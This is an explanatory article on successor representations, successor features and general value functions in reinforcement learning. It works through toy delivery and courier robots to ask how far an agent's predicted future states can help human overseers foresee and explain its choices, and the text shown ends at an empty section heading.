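# Successor representations as a window into what reinforcement learners anticipate

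## What it means to ask what a learning agent expects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring the most reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to beat people at Atari games and Go, and to control fusion reactors. Such an agent can also learn a successor representation, which is a prediction, for each situation, of how often the agent will later find itself in every other situation, with visits further in the future counting for less. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993. Engineers have since used it to carry knowledge from one task to another, and neuroscientists have used it to model how the brain anticipates events. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews both lines of work.

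The same prediction might also interest the people who oversee an agent. If a table of numbers shows where an agent is likely to end up, perhaps a person can read the table before the agent gets there. Whether that works depends on whose prediction the table holds and what is being predicted. Different answers to these questions are easy to confuse, so a toy example helps to separate them.

### A delivery robot

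A robot starts each morning at a charging point, S, and drives into a corridor, C. From there it gets to the depot, D, nine times out of ten. One time in ten it takes the wrong door and ends up in a side room, X. It then stays in D or X for the rest of the day.

S, C, D and X are the robot's states. A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail that, together with the agent's action, it determines the probabilities of what happens next. If a low battery made the wrong door more likely, "in the corridor" would no longer count as a state and would have to be split into "in the corridor with a low battery" and "in the corridor with a full battery". The actions are the options the robot can choose between. At S, for example, it can drive on or wait. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to pick an action in each state. This robot's policy is to always drive on.

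After every step the robot receives a number, the reward. Suppose it hands out parcels at the depot, so each step that ends in D earns one point and every other step earns nothing. The states, actions, chances and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the starting point for almost all of the theory.

The robot should care about later points as well as the next one, but usually not equally. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an event for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.8, a point on the next step counts in full, a point one step later counts 0.8, and the one after that counts 0.64. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total finite when the agent might go on forever, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it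 takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read γ as an estimate of the chance that the process continues at each step, so γ = 0.8 corresponds to a one-in-five chance that it stops.

The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from there, under a given policy. In the depot, the robot's discounted rewards sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. In the corridor, it has a 0.9 chance of getting that sum, so V(C) = 4.5. S is one step further back, and that step earns no reward, so V(S) = 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. A Q-value is the same expected sum for a given state and first action. At S, driving on has a Q-value of 3.6, while waiting one step and then driving on has a Q-value of 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88, so a robot that picks the action with the larger Q-value drives on.

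The robot can learn these figures without knowing the 0.9. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the agent adjusts each prediction toward what it just observed plus the discounted prediction it makes one step later. If the robot has 3.0 stored for S, drives into C, earns nothing and finds 4.5 stored for C, its new estimate for S is 0 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, so it raises the stored 3.0 part of the way to 3.6. Over many mornings, the stored numbers settle near the true ones.

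### What one number hides

An engineer who reads "3.6" off the robot at S learns how good the prospects are, measured in points. She does not learn what the prospects are. Here are three robots, all with γ = 0.8 and all with a policy of driving on:

| Robot | Chance of ending in D | Chance of ending in X | Points per step in D | Points per step in X | Value at C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
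| Delivery robot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Even-fork robot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Side-room robot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

The even-fork robot ends up in the side room half the time. The side-room robot makes the same trips as the delivery robot, but it gets all its reward on the one morning in ten when it takes the wrong door. All three robots have the same value.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, describe the Q-value as a bottleneck because it measures how good an action is but leaves out how or why the agent arrived at that figure. They also prove that one cannot, in general, recover the states the agent expects from the values. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, make a similar point with the example of a drone that can fly up or down.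 Up leads to a treasure chest worth four points at the end of the path, and down leads past four coins worth one point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, although the first route gives no reward until the end and the second starts giving reward almost at once.

To fix this, they have the agent predict a list of rewards, one for each coming step, instead of the sum. The list for going up is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 and the list for going down is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, which makes the difference clear. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the future by time step, and allows events as well as rewards in the list. Listing rewards by time is a real improvement, but it would not distinguish the three robots in the table, because from the corridor onward each earns an average of 0.9 points at every step,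 before discounting. Telling the even-fork robot from the delivery robot requires predicting which states each will visit. Even that does not distinguish the delivery robot from the side-room robot, since they visit the same states equally often.

### Three things "anticipate" can mean

People who work on these systems speak freely of what an agent expects, believes or anticipates. The words need not imply a mind. They do cover at least three different things:

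1. The actual future: the states that the agent's policy will in fact reach, in the environment as it really is.
2. The agent's own prediction: something the agent stores or computes about what is coming, which it may use when it chooses.
3. The observer's estimate: what a person, or another program, predicts from outside that the agent will do.

On an ordinary morning, all three can agree that the robot will probably be in the depot soon. One night, somebody leaves a pallet just inside the corridor. The robot can still enter C but can't go any further, and it can't see the pallet from S.

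The actual future is now S, then C, then C for the rest of the day, and the true value of the policy from S has dropped from 3.6 to zero. The robot still puts the depot at 90% and the value at 3.6, because it has experienced nothing that would change its stored numbers. The observer's estimate depends on what the observer knows and assumes. A night guard who has seen the pallet, and knows that the robot hasn't, will predict that the robot gets stuck. An analyst who has a month of logs but no camera will predict the depot and be wrong in the same way as the robot. Someone who sees the pallet and assumes the robot has seen it too may predict that the robot will wait at S, which is wrong for a different reason.

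Strictly speaking, the pallet also makes the description of the robot's world incomplete, because the chances of what comes after C now depend on whether there is a pallet. Murphy distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the internal state that an agent builds from its observations. The pallet is part of the hidden state but is missing from the robot's internal state. Most environments outside toy examples have this kind of gap. For example, a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it.

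How fast the robot's own prediction recovers depends on the form it takes. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model from a predictive representation. A model holds the probabilities of each single step, and the agent can run it forward to answer almost any question, while a representation stores the answers to a few questions in advance. After bumping into the pallet, a robot with a model can update its record of the corridor, run the model again and get sensible predictions for every state. A robot that stores values and uses one-step TD learning lowers the value of C while it sits there, but the value of S stays at 3.6 until it next sets out from S. Successor representations are also stored answers, so a blocked route can leave them out of date in the same way.

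An agent's prediction can differ from the actual future for several ordinary reasons. Yau and colleagues list chance in the environment, differences between the environments where the agent trained and where it now works, systematic bias in the learning method, and training on replayed past experience. For example, a robot that learned from ten trips, seven of which ended at the depot and three of which happened to end in the side room, will estimate a 70% chance of ending at the depot even if it calculates correctly.

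In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) measured where an agent went, where it reported objects to be, and where an observer predicted it would go. Their agents moved through small mazes in which they had to step on a marked square before collecting a favourite object. One time in ten, stepping on the square made the objects swap places. If the swap happened outside the agent's field of view, the agent's next move was the same as if there had been no swap, and it corrected course only later. To measure the agent's actual future, the researchers ran its policy 200 times and averaged the discounted visits to each square. To get at the agent's own view, they trained the agents to report where the objects were. For the observer's prediction, they trained a separate network that saw the whole maze, including the swaps. When a swap had been out of the agent's sight,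 this network predicted that the agent would carry on towards the old location.

The agents in this experiment computed their reports from the same internal memory that fed the policy, but the reports did not cause their moves. "The agent's own prediction" can therefore mean either a prediction the agent uses when it acts or one it produces but does not use. For example, a display on the delivery robot's lid that shows "depot, 90%" may always be accurate and still have no effect on the robot's steering.

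In a test from *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), the observer could see where a set of keys lay now, but had to recall where they had been at the start to predict where the actor would go. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) calls an agent explicable when a human observer correctly understands its intention, and it gives the agent an estimate of how the observer currently understands that intention. The agent's intention, the observer's understanding of it and the agent's estimate of that understanding can all differ.

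An agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes are often confused in the technical literature. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) separate the three in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They found that earlier work using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the inputs to a decision, often failed to distinguish them, and that the resulting explanations could be ambiguous, misleading or wrong.

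### What an overseer would want from a prediction

Beechey and colleagues ask whether a human operator should entrust a fusion reactor to an agent whose decisions she cannot understand. If she were offered a table of the states the agent expects to visit, she might hope to do three things with it.

She might want a warning before the robot acts. If the side room holds something fragile, a 10% chance of X might be reason enough to stop the robot while it is still at S. For this purpose, the robot's stored predictions are useful only as far as they match what actually happens. On the morning of the pallet, its table would show the depot at 90% right up to the collision. So the question to test is whether predicted states can show that an agent is heading somewhere bad early enough for people to act, without so many false alarms that they stop checking.

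She might want to know why the robot drove on when it could have waited. The robot's own prediction is then the right thing to look at, even if it is false. The robot entered the corridor because its stored numbers put the depot beyond it. That explanation holds despite the pallet, but it would fail if the numbers had played no part in the choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour or a single action. Yau and colleagues found in 2020 that explanations in the field identified what in the present scene drove an action but left out what the agent expected the action to achieve. By contrast, the psychologist Bertram Malle, whom they cite, estimated that around 70% of people's everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions. Do the states an agent expects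 account for its choices, or only accompany them?

Lastly, she might want a sign of the aim behind the behaviour, which looks like the hardest to get. An aim here is an outcome the agent would still act to bring about if circumstances changed, not one it merely passes through. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) repeats an old illustration in which Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, will climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at the wall. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a more exact test: an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that some other action also led to that outcome would make the other action just as good. By this test, the delivery robot foresees the side room without intending it, because guaranteeing that waiting at S would land it in X just as often would not make waiting any better.

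The opposite is true of the side-room robot, yet the two robots follow the same policy, have the same value at every step until they leave the corridor, and expect the same states equally often. If someone cuts a door straight from S to X, the delivery robot will ignore it, but the side-room robot will use it every morning once it has learned where the door leads. The third question is whether an overseer can tell from an agent's expected states which of the two robots she has before anyone cuts the door.

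## How the successor representation is defined and learned

An agent that has learned the value of one state can reuse some of what it learned for similar states, provided it has a way to judge similarity. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed treating states as similar when similar states tend to follow them. By this measure, two squares on either side of a wall can be very different even though they are neighbours on a floor plan, because a robot on one may need fifty steps to reach the other. Dayan also showed, on a navigation task, that an agent can learn a suitable description of each state by temporal-difference learning. The description is a list of numbers, one for every state in the environment, and the lists for all states together make up the successor representation.

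### Counting visits

Write M(s, s′) for the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy:

M(s, s′) = Σ γᵗ × (chance of being in s′ after t steps), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A visit now counts 1, a visit on the next step counts γ, a visit on the step after that counts γ², and so on. A visit that happens one time in ten counts a tenth as much as a certain visit at the same step.

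Take the delivery robot again, now with γ = 0.9. Starting at S, it is in S now, which counts 1, and in C one step later, which counts 0.9. From the second step on it is in D with a chance of 0.9 and in X with a chance of 0.1. The discount weights from the second step on add up to 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, so D gets 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and X gets 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81. Doing the same for the other starting states fills the table:

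| Starting in | S | C | D | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row sums to 10, because the robot is always somewhere and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Dividing a row by this total gives the share of discounted time the robot spends in each state. Starting at S, it spends 72.9% in the depot and 8.1% in the side room. *SR-Reward* (2025) shows that averaging the rows over the starting states gives the policy's occupancy measure, up to the same division by the row total. If the robot started some mornings at S and others in C, this would be the average of those two rows, weighted by how often it started in each.

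Sherstan, Machado and Pilarski (2018), in *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation*, point out that Dayan's count includes the present state, while reinforcement learning usually starts counting one step later. Carvalho and colleagues start from the next state, which is also how the robot earned its points in the earlier examples. The two versions hold the same information but give different values. At γ = 0.8, the value of S was 3.6 when the robot earned a point for each step that ended in D. It is 2.88 when the robot earns the point for being in D and the count includes the present state.

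### The matrix, and value as a weighted sum

For more than a handful of states it is easier to work with the whole table at once. Let P hold the one-step chances under the robot's policy, so that row C of P is 0, 0, 0.9, 0.1. Then P² holds the chances for two steps, P³ for three, and the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, covers zero steps. Weighting each by its discount and adding gives

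M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γP gives γP + γ²P² + …, which is M without its first term. So γPM = M − I, which rearranges to (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Gershman, Moore and colleagues observe in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that this matrix is essentially what mathematicians call the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one.

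The same algebra gives M = I + γPM. This means the row for a state is one visit to that state plus γ times the average row of the states that come next. For example, row S in the table is (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 8.1, 0.9) = (1, 0.9, 7.29, 0.81).

Rewards come in only now. Let R list the average reward in each state under the policy's choice of actions. The expected reward after t steps is PᵗR, so the value function is

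V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = MR.

The value of a state is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward for its column. If the robot earns one point per step in D and nothing elsewhere, V(S) = 7.29. Suppose someone then puts a glass cabinet in the side room, and the engineer sets a penalty of 9 for every step there. Now V(S) = 7.29 × 1 − 0.81 × 9 = 0. The robot can compute this new value without making more trips, because its chances of ending up in each room have not changed.

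Dayan describes each state by its row of M. S and C have similar rows because the robot mostly ends up in the depot from either of them. The rows for D and X have nothing in common, although both rooms open off the same corridor.

The column for X, which is 0.81, 0.9, 0 and 10, shows how much the value of each starting state would rise if the reward in X rose by one point per step. It is the value function for a reward of one point in X and nothing anywhere else. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) relates M to value functions for reaching arbitrary goal states. However, the 0.81 measures how much time this robot spends in X while heading for the depot. A robot heading for X might spend much more time there.

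### How far ahead the prediction looks

At γ = 0.5, the row for S is 1, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, which sums to 2. The robot makes the same trips, but S and C account for 75% of the total, compared with 19% at γ = 0.9. A visit ten steps away has a weight of 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.5. So a small entry can mean that the robot is unlikely to reach a state or that it will reach it late. A reader must know γ to tell these apart, which matters most for harms that are both rare and distant.

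AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) describes the successor representation as a weighted mixture of predictions for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with γ setting the weights. The predictions have no final step, but the sum of a row, 1/(1 − γ), gives a rough idea of how far ahead they reach, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

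The discount can also be pictured using PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. PageRank scores a page by how often a surfer who clicks links at random would land on it. In personalized PageRank, the surfer sometimes jumps back to a chosen starting page. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that this calculation is the same as the one for the successor representation, with γ as the chance of not jumping back. If somebody carried the delivery robot back to S after one step in ten, it would in the long run spend 72.9% of its time in the depot and 8.1% in the side room, which are the entries in row S divided by 10.

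### Learning the table from experience

Inverting a matrix requires knowing P. Without P, the agent can learn M from its own trips, using the same kind of rule by which it learns values. After each move from s to a next state n, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α [1(s = s′) + γM(n, s′) − M(s, s′)]

Here 1(s = s′) equals 1 in the column for s and 0 in every other column. The learning rate α sets how far each entry moves toward its target. Unlike the rule for values, this rule uses a count of visits instead of the reward and computes a separate error for each column.

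Suppose every entry in the robot's table starts at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot reaches the depot on each of its first three mornings. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it updates the table on only three moves a day: from S to C, from C to D, and one step of staying in D.

When the robot leaves S on the first morning, row C holds only zeros. The target for row S is therefore 1, 0, 0, 0, and the row moves halfway there, to 0.5, 0, 0, 0. Rows C and D change in the same way, so each row now predicts only its own state. On the second morning, row C has a 0.5 in its own column, so the target for row S is 1, 0.45, 0, 0. After this update, row S predicts the corridor but not yet the depot. When the robot then leaves C, it uses the 0.5 stored for the depot to add the depot to row C. The update to row S can then include the depot on the third morning.

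| Morning | Row S after leaving S | Row C after leaving C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.225, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0.225, 0 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101, 0 | 0, 0.875, 0.551, 0 |

Information about a distant state therefore moves back one step per trip. In a corridor fifty squares long, the row for the near end would take about fifty trips to reflect the far end.

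The side room takes even longer to appear in the rows. The first time the robot takes the wrong door, row X contains only zeros, so row C gains nothing from the move. Row C gets a nonzero entry for the side room on the second wrong turn, which on average comes on the twentieth morning, and row S gets one the morning after. Until then, row S has a zero for a room the robot has already visited.

Eligibility traces can speed this up. A trace is a fading record of the states the agent has just been in, and it lets a single observation correct the predictions for all of them. With traces, the depot would enter row S on the first morning. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) contrasts rules that use traces with the one-step rule, which researchers have mostly assumed since Dayan's paper. Under suitable conditions both kinds of rule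 converge to the same M, so the difference matters while the agent is still learning or when the environment has just changed.

### What a stored table can and cannot adjust to

Separating M from R helps when an agent has many things to predict. Sherstan and colleagues tested this in a grid world modelled on Dayan's. They generated fifty signals at random and had the agent start predicting a new one every fifty episodes. One method learned the discounted sum of each signal directly. The other learned only the average signal in each square and combined it with a successor representation learned at the same time. At γ = 0.9, the second method had the lower error on at least 45 of the fifty signals at every learning rate they tried. Its errors were much larger at the start, and its advantage came once M had become accurate.

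*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulated two maze tasks based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's work with rats. In the latent learning task, an agent first wandered through a maze at random and learned M. The researchers then repeatedly placed it directly on one square and rewarded it there, never letting it walk to that square. When they put it back at the start, it immediately took the shortest path to the reward, whereas an agent that had learned only values had learned nothing about how to get there.

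In the detour task, the agent first learned a route to a reward. The researchers then blocked the route and placed the agent next to the barrier, where it found the blockage. This changed the row for the square beside the barrier but not the rows for the squares leading up to it. Back at the start, the agent headed straight for the barrier. No parameter setting let it pass the test.

The asymmetry follows from the equations. A reward appears in V = MR once, so changing it changes one term of the sum. A one-step transition probability appears in every power of P, so changing it can alter the row of every state from which the agent might reach the affected spot. With the pallet in the delivery robot's corridor, the true row for S is 1, 9, 0, 0, but the stored row is still 1, 0.9, 7.29, 0.81. Psychologists have since used this asymmetry to test whether people rely on successor representations.

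The agent can avoid the problem by storing P as well and recomputing M before every decision, which Russek and colleagues also tried. But it then has to do the calculation that storing M was meant to avoid. The table below compares the options.

| What the agent stores | Size for N states | Work needed to value a state | After a reward changes | After a route changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
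| Values (model-free) | N numbers | Look up one number | Needs new trips | Needs new trips |
| Successor representation | N² numbers | One weighted sum | Right at once for the old policy | Needs new trips |
| One-step chances and rewards (model-based) | Up to N² numbers per action | Repeated calculation | Right at once | Right at once |

Researchers often place the successor representation between model-free and model-based learning, and the table shows why. Russek and colleagues doubt that the label "model-free" fits even when an agent learns M by the one-step rule, because M is itself a kind of long-run model of transitions. With 10,000 states, M has 100 million entries, so large problems need features or neural networks instead of storing M as a table.

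A row learned for the old policy can be wrong once the policy changes. If the penalty in the side room is 10, driving on from S is worth 7.29 − 8.1 = −0.81. Waiting one step and then driving on is worth 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.73, which is slightly better, so the robot waits. It makes the same comparison at every later step and stays at S indefinitely. The true row for S is now 10, 0, 0, 0, but the stored row still has 7.29 under the depot. If α is 0.5, each step of waiting reduces that entry by 5%, so it takes about 14 steps to halve. An overseer who looked at the table in the meantime would conclude that the robot was on its way to the depot.

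The robot made a sensible choice, even though its numbers were wrong for what it then did. Carvalho and colleagues describe values computed from the old M as typically a good first guess. They also show how much M can differ between policies in the same maze. Under random movement, the entry for a neighbouring square is 5.97, because the agent keeps returning to it, and the entry for a more distant square on the way to the goal is 0.16. Under the best policy, the entry for the neighbouring square is 1.0, because the agent visits it once, and the entry for the distant square is 0.66. Entries for squares off the shortest path are zero.

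Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, treat this dependence on the policy as one of the main limits of the method. They instead predict visits over longer stretches of behaviour, such as going through a doorway into the next room, which tend to remain useful when the goal moves. When they trained agents in a four-room maze to reach one goal and then another, their hierarchical version of M changed less than the ordinary one. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so its M always lags somewhat behind the current policy.

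### What the sum discards

Even an exact, up-to-date row leaves out some information. A second robot, the pass-through robot, drives the same route every morning without fail. It moves one step at a time from S to C, to the side room (X), and then to the depot, where it stays. At γ = 0.9, its row for S has 1 for S, 0.9 for C, 0.81 for X, and 0.729 + 0.656 + … = 7.29 for the depot.

This row is identical to the delivery robot's, so the two robots have the same value at S for any rewards assigned to the four states. But the delivery robot enters the side room one morning in ten and never comes out, while the pass-through robot enters it every morning and leaves after one step. If any entry into the side room breaks the glass cabinet, the delivery robot has a 10% probability of breaking it and the pass-through robot has a 100% probability.

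Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. This is true of a single row, but the complete table keeps that information, because M = (I − γP)⁻¹ can be rearranged into P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, which gives every one-step probability. The two robots differ in row X, which is 0, 0, 0, 10 for the delivery robot and 0, 0, 9, 1 for the pass-through robot. To recover the transitions this way, an overseer needs every row to be accurate, which is hard to achieve while the agent is still learning the table.

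Counting only the first arrival in each state also separates the two robots. *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that an agent can collect only once, for which later arrivals should not count. From S, the side room then gets 0.081 for the delivery robot and 0.81 for the pass-through robot.

Another option is to keep several tables with different discounts. The two robots' rows match at γ = 0.9 only because I chose the numbers to make them match. At γ = 0.5, the pass-through robot has 0.25 under both D and X, while the delivery robot has 0.45 under D and 0.05 under X.

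The entry for X is γ² for the pass-through robot and 0.1 × (γ² + γ³ + …) for the delivery robot. These are equal when γ = 0.9 and differ for any other discount between 0 and 1.

The entry for a state is a sum over future steps t, where each term is γᵗ times the chance of being in that state after t steps. All of those chances can therefore be worked out from the entry's values over a whole range of discounts. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) identifies successor representations over a continuous range of discounts with a Laplace transform, a standard encoding of a function of time that can be inverted to recover the timing. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) argues against using a single discount because it builds one time scale into the prediction, while good decisions need explicit information about when things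 will happen.

Two policies can have the same successor representation at every discount and still produce different runs. Suppose two inspection robots start at S and can visit two rooms, Y and Z. The settled robot picks a room at random on its first step and stays there, while the restless robot picks again at random on every step. After the first step, each robot always has a one-half chance of being in Y, so their rows for S match at every discount. At γ = 0.9, both rows contain 1 for S, 4.5 for Y and 4.5 for Z. The settled robot never sees both rooms on the same run, but the restless robot has a 99.8% chance of seeing both in its first ten steps. If Y contains bleach, Z contains ammonia and the wheels carry traces of each, only the restless robot can mix them and produce toxic gas.

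An engineer who foresees this danger can build it into the states, for example by splitting "in Y" into "in Y, having been in Z" and "in Y, not having been in Z". The rows for S then differ. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, one would have to keep runs separate in the prediction itself.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that keeps the different sets of future state visits a run might produce, each with its probability. In the paper's example, an agent at the fork of a T-shaped maze goes back one time in six, right half the time and left one time in three. The ordinary successor representation averages the visits from these three kinds of run, while the distributional version keeps them separate. It can therefore be used to compute the full distribution of total reward for a new reward function,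 including how bad the worst runs are, whereas the ordinary version gives only the mean. For larger problems, the paper approximates the distribution of visits with a fixed number of equally weighted generative models, each of which samples future states for one way a run might go. With ten such models, an outcome that happens on one run in a thousand is too rare to get its own model.

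## Successor features and other forms for large problems

The delivery robot's table has 16 entries. A robot that steers by camera cannot have such a table, because it would need a row and a column for every possible picture, and there are about 10³⁰ possible pictures even at ten by ten pixels in pure black and white. If the state includes continuous quantities such as speed or joint angles, the robot almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so it would rarely reuse a row it had updated. It also could not apply what it learned from one picture to a nearly identical one, because each picture has its own row.

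According to Carvalho and colleagues, researchers have scaled two relatives of the successor representation to large problems. Successor features replace the long list of future states with a short list of features worth counting. Successor models learn a probability distribution over future states.

### Counting features instead of states

A feature is a number that the agent can compute at every step, such as the energy it has just used. Write φ for the list of chosen features. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted sum of φ when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

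ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ holds the features of the first step, φ₂ those of the second, and so on. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, presented this as a generalization of Dayan's idea. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features, with the weights in a list w. Then the discounted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the discounted features:

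Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

This is V = MR with features in place of states. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the successor representation. The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with features replacing visits in the earlier rule, and it can learn w by fitting the rewards it receives to the features it observes.

Suppose a courier robot has three features: energy used, steps that end in a restricted zone, and parcels delivered. It stands at junction A and has to pass junction B to reach its customer. From A to B it can take a two-step short cut, whose first step ends in the restricted zone, or a four-step detour. From B to the customer it can take a two-step short cut through an open corridor or another four-step detour. Each step uses one unit of energy. The robot delivers its parcel on the last step and switches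 off.

The robot has two stored policies. The hurried policy takes both short cuts, and the cautious policy goes the long way both times. With γ = 0.9, a weight of −0.1 for energy and a weight of 10 for parcels, the numbers at A are:

| Policy | Energy | Restricted zone | Parcels | Value if the zone has weight 0 | Value if the zone has weight −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried | 3.44 | 1 | 0.73 | 6.95 | 1.95 |
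| Cautious | 5.70 | 0 | 0.48 | 4.21 | 4.21 |

As with the successor representation, the engineer can compute the new values without any new trips. She can also see why the hurried policy lost value, which she could not work out from the fall from 6.95 to 1.95 alone. Because of the discount, the 0.73 under parcels means one certain parcel on the fourth step (0.9³), not a 73% chance of a delivery.

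### Generalized policy improvement

Neither policy is the best one under the new weights. The robot should go the long way at A, to avoid the zone, and take the short cut at B, where there is nothing to avoid. Barreto and colleagues' method for finding such combinations, generalized policy improvement, has three steps:

1. For every stored policy and every available action, compute ψ·w with the new weights.
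2. For each action, keep the highest of these values.
3. Take the action with the highest kept value, and repeat in the next state.

The first step needs values for actions that a policy would not itself choose. Suppose that each policy turns the robot round as soon as it finds itself on the wrong route. The values are then:

| Policy | Short cut at A | Long way at A | Short cut at B | Long way at B |
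| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried | 1.95 | 1.39 | 8.81 | 6.95 |
| Cautious | −1.78 | 4.21 | 5.44 | 6.95 |

The highest value at A is 4.21, so the robot goes the long way. The highest value at B is 8.81, so it takes the short cut. The combined route is worth 5.44 from A, more than either stored policy. The robot needed both rows to find this route, because it would take the short cut at A using only the hurried row and the long way at B using only the cautious row.

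If the stored values are exact, the method guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. This is because taking the highest-valued action once and then following the stored policy that gave it that value is at least as good as following any stored policy from the start. The same is true at every later state. If the stored values are off by up to ε, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99.

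The guarantee assumes that the environment still works as it did when the agent learned ψ. If someone blocks the open corridor, the stored values near B are wrong and ε is large. The guarantee also assumes that the features and weights reproduce the new reward, and any mismatch counts towards ε. Carvalho and colleagues state the guarantee only for new tasks whose weights are combinations of the training tasks' weights, but Barreto and colleagues' theorem does not need that condition. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, and uses the rewards of earlier tasks as the features.

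A second theorem limits how much worse the new policy can be than the best possible one. This loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of ε and a term that grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent already has an optimal policy. The bound is therefore smaller when the agent has solved a similar task, but it can still be very loose. For the courier robot, it allows a loss of 141 on a route worth 5.44, when the actual loss is zero.

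Barreto and colleagues tested the method with an agent that collected objects in four rooms. They changed the reward for each class of object every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another agent that also reused its old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as an agent using ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, they trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others on which it had never trained.

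The row that wins the comparison can mislead an overseer about what the courier robot will do. At A, the robot goes the long way because of the cautious policy's row, which predicts 5.70 units of discounted energy. It then switches to the hurried policy at B and uses only 4.69. The winning row explains the choice at A, but it forecasts a policy that the robot will abandon halfway. If the open corridor contained something fragile, even a feature that counted collisions would show none in the winning row. Predicting what the robot will actually do requires computing successor features for the combined policy.

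*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) replaces the list of stored policies with the set of all feature totals that any policy could reach from a given state. From A, this set would include the totals for a delivery that spends no time in the restricted zone, so an overseer could tell that a robot that entered the zone had an alternative. The exact computation is practical only in small environments that the programmer fully knows.

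### General value functions

Each entry of ψ is a value function with a feature in place of the reward. A general value function (GVF) extends this to any signal, such as motor temperature or bumps per minute, and each GVF can have its own policy and discount. As Barreto and colleagues point out, successor features are a special case. They are a list of GVFs that share one policy and one discount, with signals chosen so that a weighted sum of them gives the reward.

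The signal that a general value function (GVF) predicts doesn't have to affect the reward. An engineer who worries about noise can add a microphone reading to the courier robot's features and give it a weight of zero. The robot then behaves as before, and she gets a forecast of how much noise it will make. She could also use the forecast as a constraint, and some agents choose actions directly from GVFs. A GVF forecasts only the signal she picked, and it is as easy to interpret as that signal.

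### Learned features and how they collapse

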